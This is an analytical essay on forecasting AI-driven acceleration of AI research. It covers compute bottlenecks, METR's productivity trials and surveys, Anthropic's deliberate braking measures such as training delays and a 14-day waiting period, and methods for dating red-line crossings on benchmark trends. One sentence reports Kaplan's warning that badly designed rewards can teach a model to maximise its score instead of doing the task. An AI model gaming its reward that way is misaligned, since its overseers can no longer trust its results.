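An AI that has a thousand ideas a day still has to test them, and some tests need thousands of chips. Chan and colleagues list this need for chips among the obstacles that could dampen a feedback loop. How much it dampens the loop depends on whether labour can replace experiments. A better researcher may choose more promising experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. In Greenblatt's equation, more labour always raises progress, so such substitution always helps a little. If instead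 every idea needs one full-size run, ten times as much labour produces no more results from the same chips.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to test whether labour and computing power can replace each other. They found that the two could in one version of the analysis, but not in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that limits on experiment compute would stop progress within a year, though it had little confidence in that finding.

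If computing power is scarce, growth in it may also explain part of the speed-up that has already happened. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since otherwise their ideas pile up untested. With Greenblatt's exponents, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain. Multiplying that by the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half. However, he infers the extra computing power from the incentive rather than observing it. If he is right, part of the steeper slope will last only as long as Anthropic can keep expanding its research compute at the faster rate, and limiting that compute would be an effective way to slow progress.

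### How much AI labour a doubling takes

Even without a bottleneck, AI has to speed up researchers by far more than two times to double a developer's pace. Cotra works this out in steps:

- Efficiency is only one of the two inputs to effective compute. If computing power grows as before, efficiency must improve two to three times as fast.
- Labour is only one of the inputs to efficiency. If experiments matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in efficiency, which is four to nine times.
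- After months of faster progress, ideas are harder to find. Cotra guesses that the gain now has to be about ten times.

With computing power growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the first step gives 2.8 and the second 7.7. Other estimates are of the same order. Greenblatt estimates that a doubling requires about five times as much labour, and he says the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times as much.

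Anthropic's own estimate of the productivity gain needed to double AI progress was much higher. The Mythos Preview system card of April 2026 reported that staff estimated their current gain at fourfold, and that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt disputed both estimates. He argued that if "fourfold" meant every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, across thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding, AI progress would already be running at about 1.75 times its normal speed, close to Anthropic's red line. He thought this very unlikely, and guessed that the true gain in labour was about 1.55 times. He also expected that a real fortyfold gain would far more than double progress.

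Greenblatt concluded that the survey did not measure labour in the sense the threshold requires, and that Anthropic should publish what it meant. Anthropic gave more detail in its next system card. Greenblatt's scepticism about the survey holds up well, but his forecast was too low. Thezvi notes that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9 times the earlier pace.

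### Why personal gains exceed company-wide ones

When AI speeds up some tasks, the others take up a growing share of the time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of a company's work 12 times faster, that work takes 6.7% of the original total time. The remaining work still takes 20%, so the total falls to 26.7% and the company works 3.75 times faster overall. Infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster, because people would still have to do the remaining work.

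The next table shows the resulting slope, calculated with a twelvefold gain throughout, the square-root rule for labour, and the growth rates from the start of this section.

| Share of work sped up 12 times | Speed of the work as a whole | Speed of efficiency gains | Slope relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 12 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

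A company gets twice as much done if about 55% of its work goes 12 times faster, but about 95% has to go that much faster to double its slope. Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 12 times in October. Under these assumptions, the new slope could be anywhere from slightly above the old one to more than double it, depending on how much of their work the staff had in mind.

People also tend to judge the speedup by the wrong work. After getting a stronger model, they remember the tasks that used to fill the week and now take an hour, but overlook the tasks that now slow them down most. They may also count work they would never have done without AI. A researcher who makes 20 charts in the time one used to take is 20 times faster at making charts, but may have needed only two.

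The formula doesn't always err in the same direction. It doesn't account for the fact that a company can move people to a bottleneck, or that faster coding can make new kinds of experiments practical.

### Evidence from trials

Developers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong, as METR's well-known 2025 trial showed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task (Fortune, 2025). They expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

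Those results describe tools from February to June 2025. In August METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) reported in February that it had become hard to find people willing to work without AI. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

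The true gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI dropped out. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

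In the trials, AI gave experienced programmers no clear benefit in early 2025 and probably helped them by the end of that year. These results are weak evidence about late 2026. The trials also involved open-source software, where a developer with years on a project may gain less from AI than a researcher who writes a new script for every experiment. METR's later pilot on a fixed research task avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks.

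### Evidence from surveys

Surveys are much easier to run and give larger estimates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported a median gain of 3 times in the speed of people's work and 1.4 to 2 times in its value, depending on how it asked the question. Value rises less than speed because people spend some of the time they save on less useful work.

Survey respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 fell within the period of METR's original trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the survey answers are inflated. But METR staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

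Anthropic's internal surveys have the same weakness and less data. In February 2026, sixteen people answered the survey for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. That month Amodei, the chief executive, guessed in a podcast interview that coding models sped up the company as a whole by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Both estimates could be correct, because making employees 2.5 times as productive at their own tasks may still speed up the company by 20% or less.

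Staff estimates of their gains rose to 4 times for Mythos Preview in April and to 12 times for the strongest internal model in October. If people overstate their gains by a constant factor, the threefold rise is still informative even though the individual figures are not. But the questions and the groups surveyed changed between surveys.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic also counts what Claude does, which removes self-assessment. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account of the company's latest announcements by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems. El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle* reports that Anthropic has published three measures of its pace of development.

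The share of code that Claude writes cannot be converted directly into research speed. If programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and Claude instantly does 80% of the programming, the researcher saves 32% of their time and works about 1.5 times as fast. The saving is smaller if people have to review the code. Once Claude writes 80% of the code, its share can rise by at most 20 percentage points, however much research speeds up.

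The share of research that Claude leads rose to 26% by August, and this rise is a more useful sign of lasting change. An assistant can speed up only the parts of a project that a person hands over, so the person's pace sets the limit. A model that leads a project removes that limit, and the company can run as many such projects as its computing power allows. In the growth equation, this raises γ. However, people still supervise this work, and Claude may lead mostly the easier tasks. The Indian Express reports that in October METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

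### Deliberate braking

A developer can also slow its own progress. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several steps that would do this in different ways.

#### The delayed training run

Anthropic will extend the six-week delay to its next pretraining run if its security and alignment work is not ready by January 2027. A delay is the opposite of a jump, since it moves the trajectory later by a fixed amount, and it doesn't change the slope afterwards.

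The model should lose less than six weeks of progress, because researchers can keep looking for better methods while they wait. Efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 23% in six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements. Anthropic can also continue reinforcement learning on its existing models, which was enough to raise the Sonnet models by 10 points.

Moving staff to safety work could affect the slope of progress itself. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, before it decided to move more than 100 others. It now assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. If the transfers removed a tenth of the labour behind capability research, then by the square-root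 rule efficiency would improve about 5% more slowly for as long as those people stayed away. Safety work could recover some of that lost speed, for example if better monitoring lets the company trust Claude with more research.

#### The waiting period

Amodei compares a waiting period, such as the 14 days Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for capability research, to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers can use older models in the meantime, so how much the wait slows their work depends on how much better the new model is.

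Anthropic's recent internal models arrived roughly six weeks apart. A two-week wait keeps each model out of capability research for about a third of the time until the next one arrives. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the last, the wait slows research by about 3%, too little to show up in benchmark scores. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, researchers would always be one or two generations behind, which would slow research by 10–20%.

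The wait matters more if the loop speeds up. If each generation took only two weeks to build the next, a 14-day wait would halve the pace. It also limits progress to 26 generations a year, however capable the models become, while a wait of 60 to 90 days limits it to four to six. The rule therefore does little to slow current progress but would limit a runaway acceleration. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which slows research in the same way. Its pause in general releases does not have this effect, because staff can still use models that the public cannot.

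#### Whether the brakes hold

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the October prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

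OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss would be easier to verify, but it would slow only one source of progress. Kaplan's figures show that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the AECI. Developers could respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards there can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

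## Whether the long-run or the recent trend has predicted better

Since March 2025, the recent trend in benchmark results has predicted later results better than the long-run trend. Its predictions held up when forecasters measured the trend over about a year, but projections from a single jump were far too steep. Benchmarks have been less reliable for predicting real work inside AI companies, and several prominent forecasters expected a smaller research speed-up in 2026 than METR found.

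### The forecast of March 2025

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, but they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, perhaps doubling every three to five months. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every d months, it reaches 2^(m/d) hours after m months.

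By November 2026, 20 months later, doubling every seven months would have given about 7 hours, doubling every five months 16 hours, and doubling every three months about 102 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average.

The table compares the same projections with earlier results too, all in hours.

| Month | Model | 7-month doubling | 5-month doubling | 3-month doubling | Measured |
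|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 12 |
| November 2026 | Best public model | 7 | 16 | 102 | 27 |

All four results are above the long-run projection and within the recent range. They are not independent tests, because an early lead over the long-run line carries into the later rows. The recent range is also very wide. By November 2026, a doubling time of three months was too high by about 1.9 doublings, and one of seven months was too low by about the same amount. A forecaster who had picked four months, the middle of the range, would have predicted 32 hours.

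For a red line, the error in the date matters more. If a developer had set a line at 27 hours, the seven-month rule would have put the crossing in December 2027, 13 months late. Assuming a five-month doubling time would have given a date four months late, and assuming three months would have given one nearly six months early.

The last row comes from METR's new, harder tasks and the others from its older test. If the new tasks make horizons look twice as long as the old ones would, the comparable result is 13.5 hours and the average doubling time is 5.3 months. The new tasks would have to inflate horizons 3.7-fold for the seven-month rule to be right. An earlier change of tasks, when METR enlarged its test in January 2026, left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. However, METR had not retested any model from before 2023, so the oldest part of the trend could not have changed.

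The change of tasks also makes it harder to judge a prediction from early 2026. Some forecasters expected horizon growth to return to a seven-month doubling time by the end of that year or in 2027, because they thought the rapid gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would run out. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November contradicts this prediction. The table seems to support it, since the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November means a doubling about every eight months, but this is weaker evidence because the true February figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR's figure is an average, so growth may still have slowed in the latest few months, and the forecasters had allowed until 2027 for the full effect.

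The result is clearer for forecasts starting in August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported doubling times of about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. GPT-5's horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. By METR's November update, 470 days later, a 210-day doubling time would give a horizon of 11 hours, while a 135-day doubling time would give 25.5 hours, very close to the measured 27.

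### The same test on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster in August 2025 could have used the ECI's slope from the first reasoning models (136.6 points on 12 September 2024) to GPT-5 (150 points on 7 August 2025), which is 14.8 points a year. Including earlier years would have lowered the slope, since models without reasoning improved by only about 6 points a year. A forecaster could also have used the full 20-point gain from September 2024 to September 2025, which includes the jump when reasoning models arrived. The table extends each slope from GPT-5's score.

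| Slope (points per year) | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 156 | 156 | 158 |
| 14.8 | 166 | 166 | 169 |
| 20 | 171 | 171 | 175 |
| Highest score by that date | 162.5 | 169 | 174 |

On 1 September, a slope between 6 and 14.8 points would have predicted best. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and since then the 14.8-point slope has been too low. Any slope lowered by including the slower years would have been worse. The 20-point slope's prediction was nearly right in November but 9 points too high on 1 September, so its accuracy depends heavily on the scoring date.

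This test is less strict than it looks because Epoch AI has recalculated the scores since August 2025, so nobody had exactly these numbers at the time. Astra's score was first published as 166. In Epoch AI's stricter comparison of curves, a line that restarted with reasoning models also predicted later scores better than a single line through the whole record.

Either rule would have given a wrong forecast in June 2024. The best score then was 130, and a rise of 6 points a year from there gives about 144 in November 2026, which is 30 points too low. Neither rule can account for a new training method in advance, but the recent rule's forecasts improve sooner afterwards because it drops the old data.

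OpenAI has published a slope of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for its own version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's 14 since late 2024 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). The company says its models score higher on its own version than on the original. Even at face value, OpenAI's slope is only 17% steeper, so its progress has stayed close to the recent trend.

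### What happened after large jumps

Forecasting from the recent trend fails when that trend is just the gap between two models. The first reasoning models raised OpenAI's best ECI score by 7.6 points in a day. The slope over the next 11 months was 14.8 points a year, more than twice the old pace but far below the rate implied by the jump.

Claude Mythos Preview led to the same mistake in April 2026. Anthropic's steepest estimate, based on a two-month gap, proved wrong as soon as Mythos 5 came out. Its mildest estimate, based on more than four months, was 1.86 times the old slope, close to the 1.9 that METR estimated in the autumn. The two estimates are not independent, however, because METR's includes the jump at Mythos Preview. Anthropic's September view that the jump had not changed the pace now looks too cautious.

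Predictions of large jumps have also been unreliable. In 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring a horizon of 8 hours by August, which would have taken three doublings in five months. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been faster than the historical rate but without a very large jump.

### Benchmark forecasts against real work

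The strongest case against steep extrapolation comes from records of work that staff give AI agents. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths projected for METR's chart from ECI scores are still 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

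Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about three and four, or two doublings. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

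A constant 33-fold gap would delay a crossing by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, without changing the slope. Naam's more important claim is that the gap at 80% success is growing. If it is, the benchmark slope is also wrong for real work.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

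| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the task length doubled about every five months, at the slow end of the range reported in March 2025. At 80%, it barely grew, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% lengths depend heavily on the shape of the curve, because they are far shorter than any task in these two ranges. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. This comparison doesn't depend on the curve, and it implies that the task length more than doubled in seven months at these low success rates.

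The results differ because many failures have little to do with task length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models. If an agent fails 15% of tasks regardless of their length, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better models may then handle much longer tasks while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changes. These failures still matter to anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised.

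The main reply to Naam is that the tasks may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to delegate what agents do well. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the gap means, and that models' judgement has improved. METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

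An earlier forecast shows how the two kinds of evidence diverged. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt wrote on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the trend pointed to horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Both figures were too low. METR's 80% estimate for an early Mythos Preview was already 3 hours 6 minutes in spring 2026. He also suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate the length of engineering tasks agents could do inside a company. Applied to the 27-hour horizon, this gives 13.5 hours, about six times the length implied by OpenAI's October figures.

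Greenblatt also worked out that for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to come true, agents would have to usually succeed at two-week engineering tasks by June 2026 and at tasks that take many months by September. OpenAI's agents were failing at most two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. The comparison involves another company and a broader mix of work, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain. Greenblatt also judged that Amodei was too early in predicting that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025.

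### Forecasts of the research speed-up

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI agents taking over AI research within about two years. It predicted faster growth in task length than occurred. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes that November. Another reader noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

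On research speed, the scenario now looks too slow. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write it, calculate that METR's estimate for Anthropic puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*). The scenario can be wrong in both directions if less capable models speed up research more than it depicts. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

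Kokotajlo and Lifland had meanwhile come to expect slower progress than their own scenario described. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance that benchmark trends and other indicators would speed up as they did. A forecaster who had given 20% would deserve five times as much credit, though events given a 4% chance do sometimes happen. Lifland's median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report. Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have changed their forecasts sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

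Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR considers a factor of 1.3 to 3 plausible for Anthropic, but that range covers all causes, while Greenblatt was forecasting only the effect of AI. If Toby Ord is right that the total is only 1.4, and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. If the total is 1.9, METR's best estimate, the same 80% share puts AI's contribution at about 1.7, and Greenblatt's forecast was clearly too low. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. That would favour Greenblatt's forecast, though they leave AI's share open.

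In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimates were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

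Neither answer has been proved right or wrong yet. If the pace began the last possible period, 2027–2028, at 1.9 and rose steadily, it would have to reach 4.1 by the end to average 3. This calculation is rough, because METR's 1.9 applies to one company's benchmark scores and uses a later baseline. The groups' view of the causes has held up so far. Both thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic.

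The study also suggests which evidence would have changed the forecasts. If AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on day-long benchmark tasks would barely change either group's estimate, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. By that standard, METR's 27-hour result is weak evidence about whether a threefold speed-up will happen.

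### What the record supports for each kind of threshold

The slope of the past year or so has predicted better than the long-run average for level thresholds that depend on checkable tasks. Forecasts that used the long-run slope from March 2025 were more than a year too late. The recent benchmark slope is probably too steep for a level threshold that requires reliable work without supervision. In OpenAI's data, the 80% length may even have grown more slowly than a seven-month doubling time implies, but the data cover only seven months at one company.

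There is much less evidence for rate thresholds. It includes two accelerations, one across the industry with reasoning models and one at Anthropic since October 2025, and neither the long-run nor the recent trend predicted them. Once progress had sped up, assuming the new pace would last worked better than assuming the old one would return. The faster ECI slope has held for two years, and Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time worked for another 15 months. But these tests involve a constant speed-up, and forecasting the date of a future crossing requires extrapolating a rising one, which none of them shows to work.

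Anthropic's November 2026 determination adds little to this record. It covers only one company, which draws attention because it declared a crossing. It also rests partly on expected future models, so counting it as a success for either trend would mean checking one forecast against another.

Suppose a forecaster who expects steep progress puts the chance of a real crossing by the end of 2026 at 50%, and one who expects gradual progress puts it at 10%. A crossing that everyone could verify would multiply the odds in favour of the steep view by five. Now suppose a company still below its line has a 30% chance of declaring a crossing anyway, because it expects to get there soon. The probability of a declaration is then 65% under the steep view and 37% under the gradual one, so a declaration multiplies the odds by less than two.

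## How to project the date of a crossing

To date a crossing, a forecaster needs the distance to the red line, the slope of progress, and a view of how that slope will change. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Restate the red line as a quantity that someone measures regularly, and decide exactly what counts as the event.
2. Choose a scale on which past progress has been steady and the line has a known position.
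3. Estimate the distance and the slope, each with its error.
4. Project a date under several curve shapes and give each shape a weight.
5. Allow for models that the developer uses internally but has not released.
6. If the question is when the developer will announce a crossing, add the time it takes to recognise one.
7. Report a range of dates with probabilities, including the chance of no crossing by a stated deadline.

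### Restating the line

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that changing the definition of a milestone people expect within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. Her weakest milestone, "adequacy", requires only that AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. Both definitions could fit the phrase "AI that does AI research on its own".

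A simple model by Thomas Kwa shows how much the definition matters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the share f of research tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation follows capability. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Suppose 1/v is 3, AI can do half the tasks today, and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, which is Kwa's estimate for early 2026. AI could then do 90% of the tasks after 2.6 years and 99% after 5.4. With the same inputs, defining "nearly all" as 99% instead of 90% delays the projected date by almost three years.

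Rate thresholds are harder to restate because nobody measures the pace of research directly. A forecaster could watch for a gain in labour instead, but estimates of the gain needed to double that pace range from fivefold (Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*) to fortyfold (Anthropic).

Forecasters also need a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. OpenAI announced in September that it had built its automated research intern, but FutureSearch gives only a 43% chance that the system meets the company's original description. The estimate is low mainly because that description includes the word "autonomous".

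### Choosing the scale

The most precise scale is not always the best one. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its original model used METR's time horizon, but the group could not say what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his doubling time of four months. The forecast depends far more on whether doublings get easier as the horizon grows. Kwa found that this one assumption could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049.

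By August the group preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is clearer how much of it an automated coder would provide. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to the line = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the line − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

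Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a red line at 20. Reaching the line takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the crossing around May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Time to the line |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Line at 32, as in the group's full model | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, close to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply | 15 months |
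| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 months |

The position of the line matters least here and present uplift matters most, but surveys and trials disagree widely about how large that uplift is. The group therefore also forecasts from time horizons and from the leading company's revenue, then combines the three forecasts with weights. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have been biased toward confirming their existing views.

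A coding milestone also comes before a research milestone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin points out that as AI takes over coding, staff at AI companies spend a smaller share of their time on it. Automation of the messier work that remains could lag by many years.

### A level line 16 points away

Suppose a developer has set a level threshold at 190 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November 2026, so the threshold is 16 points away. At the frontier's long-run slope of 14 points a year, the crossing is 16 ÷ 14 years away, or about 14 months. At 27 points a year, the slope between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the crossing is about 7 months away.

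If the slope starts at 14 and doubles every year, the gain after t years is:

gain = 14 × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

This reaches 16 points after about 10 months. The forecaster should also consider a slowdown. If progress fell, for example, to the 6 points a year seen before reasoning models, the crossing would be 32 months away.

The slope of 27 comes from only two models, and extending a very short trend can give absurd results. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would be as large as the world economy in early 2028.

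#### Random variation

Real scores wander around their trend. A standard way to model this is a random process with drift, in which the score rises by μ points a year on average and random variation builds up with a standard deviation of σ points after one year. The variation grows with the square root of time, so if σ is 4, it is 2 points after three months. For a line d points away, the date of the first crossing has:

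mean = d/μ

variance = dσ²/μ³

The slope appears cubed because a slower trend gives random variation more time to build up and makes each point of variation shift the date further. The table applies the formulas with σ = 4. The formulas assume a constant slope, so the standard deviation for the steepening case is an approximation based on the slope at the crossing.

| Case | Slope (points per year) | Expected crossing | Standard deviation |
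|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 6 | 32 months (July 2029) | 13 months |
| Steady | 14 | 14 months (end of 2027) | 3.7 months |
| Steepening | 14, doubling yearly | 10 months (September 2027) | 1.8 months |
| Fast | 27 | 7 months (June 2027) | 1.4 months |

The dates also have a longer tail on the late side. In the steady case, the median is 13 months, and there is an 80% chance that the crossing falls between 9 and 19 months.

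Measurement error is separate from this variation because it affects the starting distance and does not build up over time. Anthropic's recent scores have margins of about ±4 points, a standard deviation of about 2. A 2-point error moves the projected date by 1.7 months at a slope of 14 points per year and by about 0.9 months at 27.

#### Uncertainty about the slope

The formulas treat the slope as known, but it is usually the largest source of error. Suppose the slope is equally likely to be 9, 14 or 19 points a year, which puts the crossing 21, 14 or 10 months away. Lowering the slope from 14 by 5 points delays the crossing by nearly 8 months, while raising it by 5 points brings the crossing forward by less than 4. The average wait is therefore 15 months, longer than the 14 months given by the average slope.

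If the slope might be close to zero, a few extremely late dates dominate the mean, so the median and a range describe the forecast better.

#### Combining the cases

For a known slope, the chance of a crossing within t years is:

P = Φ((μt − d) ÷ (σ√t)) + e^(2μd/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + d) ÷ (σ√t))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the steepening case, the average slope up to time t can replace μ, but this substitution slightly overstates the chance.

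The weights are a judgement. The steady case gets the most weight because the slope of the past year or two has predicted ECI scores better than the alternatives. The steepening case comes next because AI's contribution to research is growing, and the fast case gets less because its evidence comes from only two models. The last column is the weighted average of the four cases.

| Months from November 2026 | Slowdown (weight 10%) | Steady (40%) | Steepening (30%) | Fast (20%) | Combined |
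|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | <1% | <1% | <1% | 21% | 4% |
| 9 | <1% | 7% | 30% | 91% | 30% |
| 12 | 1% | 35% | 88% | >99% | 61% |
| 18 | 10% | 88% | >99% | >99% | 86% |
| 24 | 30% | 99% | >99% | >99% | 93% |

The combined median is 11 months away, in October 2027, with an 80% range from June 2027 to August 2028. If the fast and steady cases swap weights, the median falls only to about 9 months, but the chance of a crossing within six months rises from 4% to 9%. Disagreements about weights therefore matter most to people who have to prepare for an early crossing.

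A combined forecast can still be too confident, because the true path may resemble none of the cases. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project had a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors the model leaves out. In the example, reserving a tenth of the weight for the possibility that the method is wrong and gives no date lowers the two-year figure from 93% to 83%.

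### Unreleased models and announcements

The invented forecast starts from a public model. If the developer's best internal model is three months ahead, the median time to the first crossing inside the company is 8 months instead of 11. A steady lead matters less for a rate threshold because it does not change the slope of the trend. However, adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models did steepen that company's trend.

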